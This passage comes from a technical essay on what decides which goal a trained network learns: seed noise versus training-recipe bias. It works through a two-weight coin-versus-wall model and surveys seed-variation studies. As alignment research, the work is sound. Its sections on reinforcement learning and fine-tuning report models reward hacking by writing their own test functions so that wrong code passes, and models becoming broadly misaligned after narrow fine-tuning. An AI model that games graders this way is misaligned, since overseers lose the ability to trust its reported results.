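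Skalse, though, mostly used "generalization" to mean low error on test data from the same source. The two sides therefore agreed on less than an overseer needs to know. Even if a small λ reliably goes with simple functions, the proxy goal may be simpler than the intended one.

### A bound that covers new inputs

Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, derived a result that does apply off-distribution. It replaces the average over training inputs with closeness on every input that might occur. Choose any setting of the weights w* as a reference, and collect all settings whose log-probabilities for every possible label, on every possible input, are within ε of those of w*. Let C(w*, ε) be the base-2 logarithm of the volume of all allowed weights divided by the volume of this set. It is the number of bits needed to specify w* to that precision. For a uniform prior and any sequence of n inputs,

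total error of the learner ≤ total error of w* + nε + C(w*, ε),

with errors in bits.

The proof starts from the probability that a Bayesian learner assigns to the whole sequence of labels, which is an average over all settings of the weights. Dropping the terms for settings outside the chosen set can only lower this average. Each remaining setting assigns the labels at least 2^(−nε) times the probability that w* does. Taking logarithms gives the bound.

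The bound does not require the inputs to come from one distribution, so it still holds if they change completely halfway through. It also holds for any finite n, whereas Watanabe's formula describes the limit of infinite data. However, its standard of closeness is much stricter. A setting must stay within ε of w* on every input, rather than on average in training, so the set is smaller and C is larger. Ruling out inputs that will never occur, such as images above a certain brightness, can lower C. Bushnaq leaves open how to estimate C in real networks and whether it follows a law like the one for λ. *The RLCT =λ first-order term for in-distribution generalization error*, a comment on the theory, suggests checking instead whether two settings produce the same hidden representations on the training data. That would be easier to measure, but two networks that match on those inputs could still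 differ on new ones.

The bound also limits only the total error, not when the errors occur. Suppose w* pursues the intended goal, and the training data fit the proxy goal equally well. The learner can then make many of its mistakes on the first inputs where the goals differ. It recovers by updating on correct labels, which the bound assumes it keeps receiving. A network whose weights stay fixed after training gets no such correction, so the bound does not rule out goal misgeneralization in that network.

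### Bayesian learning and gradient descent

Watanabe's formula and Bushnaq's bound concern Bayesian learners, but developers train networks by gradient descent, which follows a single path from a starting point to a final setting of the weights. Lau and colleagues note that the role of λ in inductive bias has been rigorously established only for Bayesian learning, though they suspect that it carries over to gradient descent. Wang and Murfet likewise call the link a hypothesis with some theoretical and experimental support.

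Skalse considers gradient descent close enough to Bayesian sampling in practice, while Murfet thought the difference was probably larger. One commenter noted that networks sometimes memorize a table of modular sums even though a general solution is available, and argued that only the difference between the two processes could explain this. Skalse replied that memorization has some posterior probability, so a Bayesian sampler would also produce it occasionally. Settling this would require comparing how often gradient descent produces each solution with how often Bayesian sampling would produce it.

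Lau and colleagues' experiments on image classifiers give some evidence that the solutions training finds do not exactly match the posterior. The posterior depends on the data, architecture and prior, but not on the learning rate. Yet changing the learning rate changed the learning coefficient λ of the solutions that training found. An optimizer can therefore have a bias that the posterior does not include.

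If gradient descent sampled from the posterior, the odds between two goals would determine how often each appeared across random seeds. Two goals with equal coefficients and odds of 60 to 40 would appear in about 60% and 40% of runs, however much data of the same kind the developer added. If the coefficients were unequal, nearly all runs would learn the same goal given enough data.

They might all agree on the proxy goal. Levine remarks that the theory does not imply that the selected solution is the intended one rather than a shortcut that matches it only on the training distribution. If going right constrains fewer weights than finding the coin, a Bayesian learner will favor going right, and each additional level with the coin at the right end will strengthen that preference.

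## A two-weight model in which either answer can hold

In a model with only two weights, we can calculate where training ends. The loss and the learning coefficient are the same at every solution, yet the seed decides the learned goal under some recipes and the recipe decides it under others. The model computes

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

Suppose an agent moves along a line. Feature x₁ is its signed distance to a coin and x₂ its signed distance to the end wall, with positive values to the right. The agent goes right if its output is positive and left if it is negative. In training the coin is always at the wall, so the two features can differ only in their units. Each training input therefore has the form s·(1, c), where s is the signed distance to the coin and c is the ratio of the units, and the target output is s. An agent that relies on x₁ has the intended goal of reaching the coin, and one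 that relies on x₂ has the proxy goal of reaching the wall.

With squared error, the training loss is

L(w) = ½ E[s²] (w₁ + c·w₂ − 1)²,

where E[s²] is the average of s² over the training inputs. The loss is zero everywhere on the line w₁ + c·w₂ = 1. At one point of this line, (1, 0), the agent uses only the coin, and at another, (0, 1/c), only the wall. The points between them mix the two. Since the loss depends on a single combination of the weights and ignores movement along the line, λ is 1/2 at every point of it.

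### Where gradient descent ends

The gradient of this loss is E[s²](w₁ + c·w₂ − 1) times the vector (1, c). Every step therefore runs along (1, c), which is perpendicular to the zero-loss line, and training ends at the point of the line nearest to the start. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, prove this for all linear models with squared error. As long as training reaches zero loss, neither the step size nor the batch size changes the endpoint. From starting weights (a, b), the final weights are

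w₁ = a + k and w₂ = b + ck, with k = (1 − a − cb)/(1 + c²).

Now take the probe input (1, −c), with the coin to the right and the wall equally far to the left. The output there is

w₁ − c·w₂ = (1 − c²)/(1 + c²) + 2c(ca − b)/(1 + c²).

The first term depends only on the encoding, and the second also depends on the seed. If a and b are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the output has mean (1 − c²)/(1 + c²) and standard deviation 2cσ/√(1 + c²).

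When c = 1, the mean is zero, so half the runs go to the coin and half to the wall, however small σ is. The seed noise is therefore one bit.

With c = 2, the mean is −0.6 and the standard deviation is 1.79σ. At σ = 0.1, a run goes to the coin only if its output is at least 3.35 standard deviations above the mean, which happens in about 0.04% of runs. At σ = 1, it happens in about 37%. If the developer changes the units so that c = 1/2, the mean becomes +0.6, and at σ = 0.1 practically every run goes to the coin. Changing the units can therefore reverse the goal that nearly every seed produces, even though the units carry no information about the task.

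A Bayesian learner would give the same frequencies. Suppose its prior over the weights is the same normal distribution and the data rule out all weights off the zero-loss line. Its posterior is then the prior restricted to that line, which is a normal distribution centered on the point nearest the origin with standard deviation σ. Gradient descent produces the same distribution across seeds because its steps never change the position along the line. Since the learning coefficients are equal, more training levels with the coin at the wall would not change the 37%.

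### Changing the optimizer

Sign descent moves every weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of each component of the gradient:

w ← w − η·sign(∇L(w)).

Theorists often use sign descent as a simplified version of Adam. When c = 2 and both weights start at zero, gradient descent moves w₂ twice as fast as w₁ and ends at (0.2, 0.4). From the same start, sign descent raises both weights equally and stops at (1/3, 1/3) if its steps shrink near the end.

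In this model Adam ends there as well. It divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of that weight's gradients. The gradient for w₂ is always c times the gradient for w₁, so the division cancels c. A lemma in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues, 2017) covers this case for Adam and the related optimizers AdaGrad and RMSProp when training starts at zero.

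On the probe (1, −0.75), the weights from gradient descent give an output of 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so the agent goes to the wall. The weights from sign descent give 0.333 − 0.25 = +0.083, so the agent goes to the coin. Both agents have zero loss and λ = 1/2. If each optimizer produces half the runs, the recipe bias is one bit, all of it hidden.

The flip depends on the probe. On an input (1, −r), the agent trained with gradient descent goes to the wall when r is above 0.5, while the one trained with sign descent does so only when r is above 1, so both go to the wall on the earlier probe, (1, −2). Random starting weights also make the difference between the two methods less sharp. The table gives the share of runs that go to the coin when c = 2.

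| Probe | Optimizer | Start at zero | σ = 0.1 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −0.75) | Gradient descent | 0% | 21% | 47% |
| (1, −0.75) | Sign descent | 100% | 74% | 53% |
| (1, −2) | Gradient descent | 0% | 0.04% | 37% |
| (1, −2) | Sign descent | 0% | 4% | 43% |

For the first probe at σ = 0.1, the recipe bias has shrunk to about 0.22 bits and the seed noise is about 0.78 bits. At σ = 1, the outcome depends almost entirely on the seed.

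Gradient descent can be safer than sign descent. With c = 1/2, gradient descent from zero ends at (0.8, 0.4) and sign descent at (2/3, 2/3). On the probe (1, −1.5) their outputs are +0.2 and −0.33, so this time gradient descent produces the agent that goes to the coin. Wilson and colleagues constructed a larger example in which equal weights do badly. One feature equals the correct label, which is +1 or −1. Two more are always 1, and each of the others is nonzero in only one training example. When positive examples are in the majority, gradient descent finds a rule that makes no mistakes on new data. The adaptive methods give the first three features equal weight. A new input then scores in proportion to its label plus 2, which is always positive, so the rule labels every new input positive.

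Settings that a developer might choose only for speed can also affect which zero-loss point training reaches. Gunasekar and colleagues studied other optimizers on the same training example, input (1, 2) with target 1. One was a form of mirror descent that multiplies weights by a factor at each step instead of adding to them. Some kinds of momentum changed which zero-loss point it reached. With another optimizer, natural gradient descent, the step size changed the point reached.

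The architecture also matters. Suppose each weight is the square of a trainable number, w₁ = u₁² and w₂ = u₂². For c = 2, λ is still 1/2 at every zero-loss solution, but each u now grows at a rate proportional to its own size, so the weight on the larger-scale feature becomes much larger than the other. If u₁ and u₂ both start at 0.01 and the steps are small, gradient descent ends near w = (0.007, 0.496), which is almost purely the proxy. Gunasekar and colleagues discuss a matrix version of this effect.

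Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that the optimizer affects what kind of solution a neural network learns, as well as how fast it learns. They take it to affect only speed in convex problems, where the loss has no separate valleys. But the two-weight loss with squared error is convex, and the optimizers still end at different weights because the loss has more than one minimum. A single flat direction is enough to create multiple minima.

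### Logistic loss

Squared error stops pushing once the output matches the target. Logistic loss, which is common in classification, never stops. For the training input (1, c) with the correct answer "right", it is

log(1 + e^(−m)), with m = w₁ + c·w₂.

This loss falls toward zero as m grows but never reaches it, so there is no finite optimum at which to measure λ. The loss still depends only on m, so agents with the same m have the same loss even if they weigh the coin and the wall differently.

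Gradient descent again moves along (1, c), but now it never stops. The part of the starting weights perpendicular to (1, c) stays fixed while the part along (1, c) keeps growing, so the direction of the weights approaches (1, c). *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves a general version for linear models. If some linear rule classifies the training data perfectly, the direction of the weights converges from any start to the maximum-margin solution. Among all weight vectors of a given length, this is the one that makes the lowest score on any training example as high as possible. In the two-weight model, it points along (1, c).

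On the probe (1, −2) with c = 2, the output is −0.6m plus the same random term as before, with standard deviation 1.79σ. Under squared error m stays at 1, while under logistic loss it can keep growing. At σ = 1, about 22% of runs with a training loss of 0.1 go to the coin. The share falls to 6% at a loss of 0.01 and 1% at 0.001, but each tenfold drop in loss takes roughly ten times as many steps. Soudry and colleagues show that for almost every dataset the distance to the final direction shrinks only like 1/log t, where t is the number of steps. A training run that stops at an ordinary loss may therefore still depend on its seed, even though by their theorem the dependence eventually vanishes.

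The one exception, even in the limit, is c = 1. The growing part of the weights then cancels out on the probe (1, −1), so the output stays at a − b however long training lasts, and the seed still determines it.

The optimizers still differ after the change of loss. Gunasekar and colleagues prove, for the closely related exponential loss, that each of a family of methods converges to the maximum-margin solution under its own measure of length, regardless of its starting weights. Sign descent measures the length of a weight vector by its largest entry, so its limit points along (1, 1), while gradient descent's limit points along (1, 2) when c = 2. On the probe (1, −0.75), every run of gradient descent therefore eventually goes to the wall, and every run of sign descent eventually goes to the coin. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves the corresponding limit for Adam in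 linear models, under a general class of learning-rate schedules.

Results on larger problems limit how far this generalizes. AdaGrad divides each step by a running total of past squared gradients, and Gunasekar and colleagues show that this total stays bounded even under exponential loss. Early gradients therefore remain a lasting part of the total, and the limit can depend on the starting weights even in a linear model. Batching can also change the limit. According to *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025), Adam can converge to the solution that gradient descent reaches if it processes one example at a time. Batching makes no difference in the two-weight model because every example's gradient points along the same line.

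The starting weights matter again in deeper networks. In *Watch Your Step*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) prove that for deep linear networks with more than two layers, trained with exponential loss and a constant learning rate, Adam has no maximum-margin preference that holds across starting points. Large gradients early in training have a lasting effect on the averages by which Adam divides its steps. These averages settle into proportions that depend on the run, and the final direction of the weights also depends on the run. If the learning rate falls fast enough, Adam does behave like sign descent late in training. Results about sign descent are therefore of little use for predicting what Adam does in a deep network unless the learning-rate schedule is known.

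### The open problem for small nonlinear networks

The two-weight model receives "distance to the coin" and "distance to the wall" as ready-made inputs. A real network has to build such features from pixels or other raw data, and they change during training. A small early advantage for one feature could then affect which features the network develops at all.

Levine poses the simplest nonlinear version as an open problem, MAIS-08, in a September 2026 collection of problems for mathematicians. MAIS-08 reduces the coin game, with its two policies "move right" and "go to the coin", to one dimension. A two-layer network learns to imitate optimal play by gradient descent on logistic loss, and the coin's position is random in a fraction ε of the training episodes. The problem is to find the probability, over random starting weights, that the trained network follows the proxy in a state where the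 two policies differ. The answer should be a function of ε, the network's width and the input encoding.

Levine regards the answer as known for linear policies, where "the encoding, not the initialization, decides". The standard theories of infinitely wide networks give the same answer if their assumptions about convergence hold. The problem is open for networks of finite width at every ε, even with only two hidden units and the coin always at the right. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a solution.

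The two-weight model suggests why ε belongs in the question. If a fraction ε of the training inputs are multiples of (1, −2) instead of (1, 2), and the target is still the distance to the coin, then the only solution with zero squared error is (1, 0), the intended goal, however small ε is. But training approaches it slowly, because the error across the old zero-loss line shrinks at a rate proportional to 5, while the error along it shrinks at a rate proportional to only about 3.2ε. With ε = 1%, shrinking the error along the line takes about 150 times as long as shrinking the error across it. If a run stops before this slower stage finishes, its weights still depend on the seed and training recipe, even though the training data contain evidence against the proxy.

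A solution to MAIS-08 would cover learned features but only two candidate policies, neither of which requires planning. To predict scheming, we would need a theory of systems that may acquire many goals, including some the developer did not list, and that can work out how their current behavior affects their later training.

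## Experiments that change only the random seed

For the two-weight model, a formula gives the share of seeds that lead to each goal. With a real network, researchers have to train it many times and count how many runs lead to each goal. They change only the seed between runs, and test every run on held-out examples and on off-distribution inputs. If all the runs do equally well on the held-out examples but behave differently off-distribution, the seed has determined behavior that the training data left open.

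### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google. That is, they trained each copy further on a smaller dataset, to judge whether one sentence implies another. All the copies started from the same pretrained BERT and used the same data and settings. Only the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT and the order of the examples varied.

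On held-out examples, the 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two runs gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. The off-distribution test, HANS, contains sentence pairs on which shortcuts give the wrong answer. One shortcut is to answer "yes" whenever all the words of the second sentence also occur in the first. It fails on "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this one, where the subject and object are swapped, the runs' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

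The table shows how the runs did on five kinds of false inference, where guessing would score 50%.

| False inference | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators mentioned the artist", so "The artist mentioned the senators" | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 points |
| "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors", so "The doctors saw the manager" | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 points |
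| "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor", so "The senators ran" | 14% | 70% | 41% | 12 points |
| "The senators were helped by the managers", so "The senators helped the managers" | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 point |
| "The managers heard the secretary resigned", so "The managers heard the secretary" | 0% | 5% | 2% | 1 point |

The seed strongly affects results on the first three kinds but barely affects the last two, which nearly every run gets wrong. Whether the same 100 networks look arbitrary or strongly biased therefore depends on the probe. Results on a single probe can also show both wide variation and bias. On subject-object swaps, the runs differ widely, but their mean accuracy of 19% shows that the training recipe is biased toward the shortcut.

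The runs did not split neatly into those that had learned the grammar of swaps and those that had not. If one group had scored 0% and the other 66%, with the same mean of 19%, the standard deviation would have been about 30 points, but it was 17. McCoy and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which runs did form clear clusters. It trained six types of network, with 100 runs each, on artificial data that fitted two rules equally well. Some types followed the same rule in every run. With other types, some runs followed the first rule far more often than the second, and some did the reverse.

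They attribute the spread in BERT to the loss having many local minima that attract the network equally, so that small chance differences determine which one it reaches. The experiment didn't test this explanation, and separate minima aren't necessary for the seed to matter, since a single flat line is enough in the two-weight model.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found the same pattern in several other fields. They contrast this pattern with cases where the training data reward a shortcut, so every run should show the same defect. In one experiment, they trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their seed. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. On brightened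 images, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. A run's accuracy on ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on the altered ones.

### Real differences and test-set noise

Two equally good networks can get different scores on a finite test by chance. This cannot explain the BERT result, because chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 17 points around a mean of 19% only if the test had about five sentences. For smaller spreads, test-set noise is a plausible alternative explanation.

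Jordan derived a way to separate the two. Suppose that a share εᵢ of the runs gets test example i wrong. If each run's errors on different examples were independent, the variance of the error rate on a test with n examples would be

(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

Subtracting this from the observed variance gives an estimate of how much the runs truly differ in quality, apart from a correction factor of n/(n − 1), which is close to 1 for a large test set.

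Jordan applied this to 1,000 image classifiers trained with one recipe. On the standard test, the observed standard deviation in accuracy was 0.118 percentage points, but the estimated true standard deviation was 0.034. This estimate rose to 0.257 on a set of sketches and about 0.18 on two other shifted sets. So the runs did differ more off-distribution, though in this case by a fraction of a percentage point. There were also no generally lucky seeds, since for all but one pair of test sets, a run's accuracy on one explained less than 1% of the variation on the other.

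Small tests are common in research on language models. *SD-Search* (2026), a study of models that answer questions by searching for information, repeated its training with five seeds. The standard deviation of the scores was 0.022 to 0.028 on a test with 125 questions, but only 0.006 to 0.010 on tests with more than 3,000. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, had the same problem when they varied the learning-rate schedule instead of the seed. They fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice and looked for runs that gave less harmful answers to other questions despite an equal or lower training loss. The largest difference in harmfulness shrank steadily as they added test questions.

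### Pretraining from different seeds

Most experiments with seeds start from one pretrained model, which probably narrows the spread of results. McCoy and colleagues expected that repeating BERT's pretraining as well would have made their runs vary even more. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each model with 20 seeds. The models' reliance on gender stereotypes varied with both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed. The narrower spread is the relevant one for a developer who will always build on the same pretrained model, but it is weaker evidence of what a second full training run would produce.

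Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, followed whole pretraining runs. They used models from *PolyPythias* (2025), a collection of fifty pretraining runs, and compared five seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. To compare two models p and q in a given context, they computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

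KL(p‖q) = Σ p(s) log(p(s)/q(s)),

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens s. It is zero if the two models give identical predictions. They averaged it over pairs of seeds and over 4,662 tokens of held-out text.

The runs went through four phases:

1. For about 16 steps, all models predict every token with nearly equal probability, so they hardly differ.
2. Up to about step 256, they learn how common each token is and become much more alike.
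3. Up to about step 2,000, they begin to use context, each in its own way, and quickly grow apart.
4. After that they slowly become more alike again, and the larger models do so faster.

The loss fell throughout, so the models were getting closer to the true distribution of text even while they diverged from each other. The smallest models ended training about as far apart as they began. Models from different seeds came to agree on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the", but they disagreed more on rare tokens at the end of training than at the start.

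These results are only weak evidence that the seed matters less as models grow, because the largest of these models was thousands of times smaller than today's largest and the text came from the training distribution. Results from other studies are mixed. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to write code, with three seeds per recipe. The standard deviation of the success rate was 0.7 to 1 point for models with 7 billion weights and at most about 0.5 points for models with 32 billion. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases, and the larger model was much less stable, with a true standard deviation of 2.08 points against 0.21 for the smaller one. D'Amour and colleagues still found a clear spread between seeds on altered images in a larger classifier that was trained on far more data.

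### Safety after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues tested how much this effect depends on the seed. They fine-tuned two small open models on each of two general question-and-answer datasets, using five seeds for each combination, and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. They then gave every saved model 440 unsafe requests and recorded the share it fulfilled.

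Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case, regardless of the seed, though the size of the increase varied. In the widest case, a Llama model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Some of this gap may be noise. Fraser and colleagues tested a single fine-tuned model five times, with the usual randomness in its wording, and its score varied. If 440 independent answers each had the same chance of being harmful, the score would have a standard deviation of about 2 points, and the highest and lowest scores of five equally safe models would differ by 9 points or more about 1% of the time. Since the study covered 20 combinations of model, dataset and training length, one gap of this size is only weak evidence that some seeds produce safer models.

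In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) studied a more dramatic change called emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, using two seeds for each. Another model scored their answers to 240 prompts on a scale from 0 to 10. A model counted as misaligned if training on insecure code lowered its score significantly more than training on secure code did.

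Two of the 12 models met this test with both seeds, three with only one, and seven with neither. But passing a significance test with one seed and failing with another doesn't show that the two runs differ. For Llama-3.1-70B, the effect was 0.99 points with one seed (not significant) and 2.06 with the other (significant). DeepSeek-V3.1 counts as consistent, although its effects of 3.06 and 4.42 points are further apart. In all five models with any significant result, the effect had the same direction under both seeds. With only two runs per model, the experiment can't show whether outcomes cluster.

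Part of this variation may come from differences in when misalignment appears. Schreiber and Goldstein saved each model several times during its roughly 40 training steps. For Qwen3-235B, the last version without significant misalignment came at step 24 with one seed and at step 12 with the other. If training had stopped at step 20, the seed would have appeared to decide whether the model became misaligned, even though both runs became misaligned with more training. The training data mattered more than the seed. After fine-tuning on reckless medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned by the same measure.

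### Political opinions and reasoning biases

Researchers have recently repeated training with several seeds to measure properties closer to values. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three language models on survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans in the United States answer differently. They used five training methods and varied the share of training answers that matched the Democratic majority from 0% to 100% in eleven steps. They ran each combination with three seeds, producing 495 final models. The seed controlled the order of the data, the starting values of the weights added for fine-tuning, and the answers sampled during reinforcement learning.

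They scored each model by the share of questions on which it sided with the Democratic majority, counting only questions on which it sided with either party. Changing the seed changed this score little, with a typical standard deviation between 0.012 and 0.076, depending on the model and method. Changing the data moved it across almost the whole range, from 0.00 to 0.99 in one series of Llama models. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers was the method with the smallest variance across seeds in all three models.

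This is good evidence that the training recipe can outweigh the seed, but the training data included paraphrases of the questions used in the seed comparison. The data therefore largely determined the answers, so we should expect little variation between seeds. The comparison doesn't show how much the seed would matter on questions that the training data leave open.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found larger differences in cognitive biases, the systematic errors of judgment that psychologists first described in people. When the researchers fine-tuned on the same instructions with three seeds, some biases stayed about the same, while others were almost absent under one seed and strong under another. General knowledge scores varied somewhat less. But when they averaged over the seeds, the pattern of biases closely matched that of the fully fine-tuned model, so the seed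 added noise around a tendency present in every set of runs.

### Reinforcement learning

A model that learns by reinforcement learning generates its own training examples, so chance has another way to affect the result. If a strategy is rare at first, the model has to try it by chance before reward can reinforce it. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied this with 325 training runs, covering 33 recipes, in which models learned to solve programming problems. The environment deliberately allowed a model to get full reward either by solving the problem or by exploiting the grader (reward hacking), for example by writing its own test function that let wrong code pass. For each run, they recorded the onset, the first training step at which at least half of the attempts were hacks.

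Runs of the same recipe reached this point at different times, and a model that hacked more often before training did not necessarily reach it sooner. To measure the noise, the researchers trained eight recipes with ten seeds each and repeatedly split each recipe's ten runs into two groups of five. The two groups' median onsets differed by 23.5% on average.

Although no one could predict when a particular run would start hacking, the spread of onsets across seeds could be predicted from the recipe. Deng and colleagues built a simulator that tracks, for each programming problem, the probability that the model solves it, hacks it or does neither. At every step, the simulator draws random attempts from these probabilities, then raises or lowers the probabilities according to which attempts earned more reward than the others. The researchers fitted it to ten runs of a smaller model. For the eight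 recipes not used in the fitting, its error in predicting the median onset was 11.3%, about half the error of estimating it from five actual runs. It also ranked the recipes by onset more accurately than the five runs did.

*hacktrace* (2026), another study of reward hacking in code, ran ten seeds at each of two values of a training coefficient and sorted the final models into three groups. "Hacking" models pass a large share of the visible tests but a much smaller share of the full set, "honest" ones do about equally well on both, and "collapsed" ones pass none.

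| Coefficient | Hacking | Honest | Collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 | 7 | 1 |

Seed noise in these results is 1.16 bits and recipe bias is 0.30 bits. Both figures are rough because they come from only ten runs. Even if the coefficient made no difference, a split as uneven as seven hacking runs to two would occur about 7% of the time.

At a coefficient of 0, the runs fell into two distinct groups. The gap between the share of visible tests passed and the share of all tests passed was at least 88 percentage points in every hacking run and at most 8 in the others. At 10, most gaps were between 8 and 33 points, and the boundary between honest and hacking runs was less sharp. The two groups at 0 are not an example of different goals with equal training scores, because the one honest run passed only 8% of the visible tests, while the hacking runs passed at least 90%. The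 honest run may never have found the hack or any other way to score well.

Noise between runs can also hide a training recipe's effect or make it seem to have one when it doesn't. *Why2Speak* (2026) compared an objective that rewarded accuracy with one that rewarded faithful reasoning, measuring how much the models' behavior depended on their reasoning. Across three seeds each, the measure ranged from −0.070 to +0.110 for the accuracy objective and from +0.063 to +0.110 for the faithfulness objective. With only one run of each, a researcher might have concluded that either objective was better, depending on the seeds.

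### From different behavior to different goals

Most of these experiments measure a skill, a rule or a habit of answering, and models can differ in these without differing in their goals. A BERT model that accepts a false inference has applied a bad rule, but its choices don't tend to bring about any particular outcome. Even the survey answers may reflect something simpler than political values. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, models trained on more Democratic answers usually came out as less Democratic. The models seem to have learned, at least in part, to prefer certain option numbers, so three seeds that agree on such a score may share that preference rather than political values.

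Direct evidence about goals comes mostly from small agents, and it is mixed. The coin agents ignored the coin under several seeds, but in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's mazes, the seed mattered more when the line was green than when it was red. A developer who tested only the red line would have attributed the learned goal to a bias in the training recipe, while one who tested only the green line would have attributed it to chance.

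## Experiments that change the optimizer, the architecture or the input encoding

To detect an inductive bias, researchers keep the training data fixed, change one part of the training setup, such as the optimizer, architecture or input encoding, and train each version with several seeds. If off-distribution behavior differs more between versions than between seeds, the part they changed affects which solution training finds. To find out whether the bias is hidden, they would also have to compare the solutions' learning coefficients λ, but most experiments so far have compared only losses or accuracies. In a few models all solutions provably share the same λ, but in the others λ may well differ, and measuring it could reveal the bias.

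### Counting brackets or checking their nesting

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers on a bracket task like Wang and Murfet's, where counting the brackets and checking their nesting fit the training strings equally well. The counting rule requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from left to right, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. They tested the models on 1,000 strings that satisfy only the counting rule, so a model that accepts them all is counting, and one that rejects them all is checking the nesting.

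The models had one, two or three layers and two or four attention heads per layer. In a transformer, attention heads determine how much each position in a text draws on the others. The researchers also used three strengths of weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly toward zero at each training step. For each of the 18 combinations, they trained 15 models, combining five sets of initial weights with three data orders. All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings of the same kind as the training strings.

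Depth had a large effect. No one-layer model learned nesting. Two-layer models tended to learn it, and only about 2% of them rejected fewer than a fifth of the probe strings. Three-layer models varied widely. Of the 90 three-layer models, 20 rejected fewer than a tenth of the probe strings and 13 rejected at least nine tenths. The number of heads had no significant effect.

Weight decay also affected which rule models favored, but the direction depended on depth. It made one-layer and three-layer models count more often and two-layer models check nesting more often. At the strongest setting, every two-layer model favored nesting. If weight decay simply favored the simpler rule, and one rule were simpler in general, it should have shifted models toward the same rule at every depth. Li and colleagues conclude that which rule is simplest depends on the rest of the setup.

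The seed still had a large influence. Changing only the initial weights, or only the order of the data, often moved the share of rejected probe strings by 10 percentage points or more, and in the most extreme case by over 90. Initial weights and data order mattered about equally. The models still formed clusters, because most of them applied one rule or another fairly consistently. Clusters also formed in a second experiment, with 79 larger language models that differed essentially only in their seed. These models learned to turn statements into questions from sentences where "move the first auxiliary verb to the front" and "move the main clause's auxiliary to the front" gave the same result. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", some models moved "doesn't" and others moved "does".

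In the bracket experiment, 18 of the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay followed neither rule and judged the probe strings by their first symbol alone. That shortcut would misclassify half of the invalid strings in training, so these models must have used another method on the training data. Li and colleagues suggest that the shortcut was left over from early training, and that later training suppressed it on familiar inputs but not on unfamiliar ones. Many one-layer models that ended up counting also seem to have used the shortcut earlier in training. No one-layer model trained with weight decay kept it.

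Li and colleagues did not measure the learning coefficient λ, so these results don't establish a hidden bias. Each rule's λ depends on the architecture, so comparing λ across rules might explain why the preferred rule changes with depth. The effect of weight decay may be harder to see in λ, because in the Bayesian theory a mild pull toward small weights belongs to the prior, which affects only the bounded term of the free energy.

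### Predicting the rule without probe inputs

Li and colleagues could often tell which rule a model would use from its attention on ordinary strings. In some models, a head at the end of the string gave positions where more brackets had closed than opened consistently more attention than all the others, or consistently less. They looked for heads that did this on at least 80% of the training-type strings that contained both kinds of position. Of the two-layer and three-layer models with such a head, 96% rejected most of the probe strings, but only 68% of the models that rejected most probe strings had such a head.

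They also compared this sign, which comes from the attention heads, with predictions from the training settings alone. Their score was the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind, so 0.5 is chance. For new models trained with familiar settings, depth, width and weight decay alone scored 0.95, and the attention heads scored 0.85. For models with a combination of depth and weight decay that the predictor had never seen, the settings scored 0.54 and the heads 0.73. A developer who has often used the same settings may therefore learn more from how earlier models turned out than from inspecting the new one, but those earlier results help little once the settings change.

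The heads were a sign that a model had learned the rule, but they did not always help the model apply it. When Li and colleagues forced all heads to spread their attention evenly, some models rejected fewer probe strings, as expected. Models with the more common type of head rejected more of them, so those heads had been making the models less likely to follow the nesting rule. Accuracy on ordinary strings fell by only 0.6 percentage points on average. The method also required knowing both candidate rules in advance, because the researchers chose the attention pattern with the nesting rule in mind.

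### Other architectures

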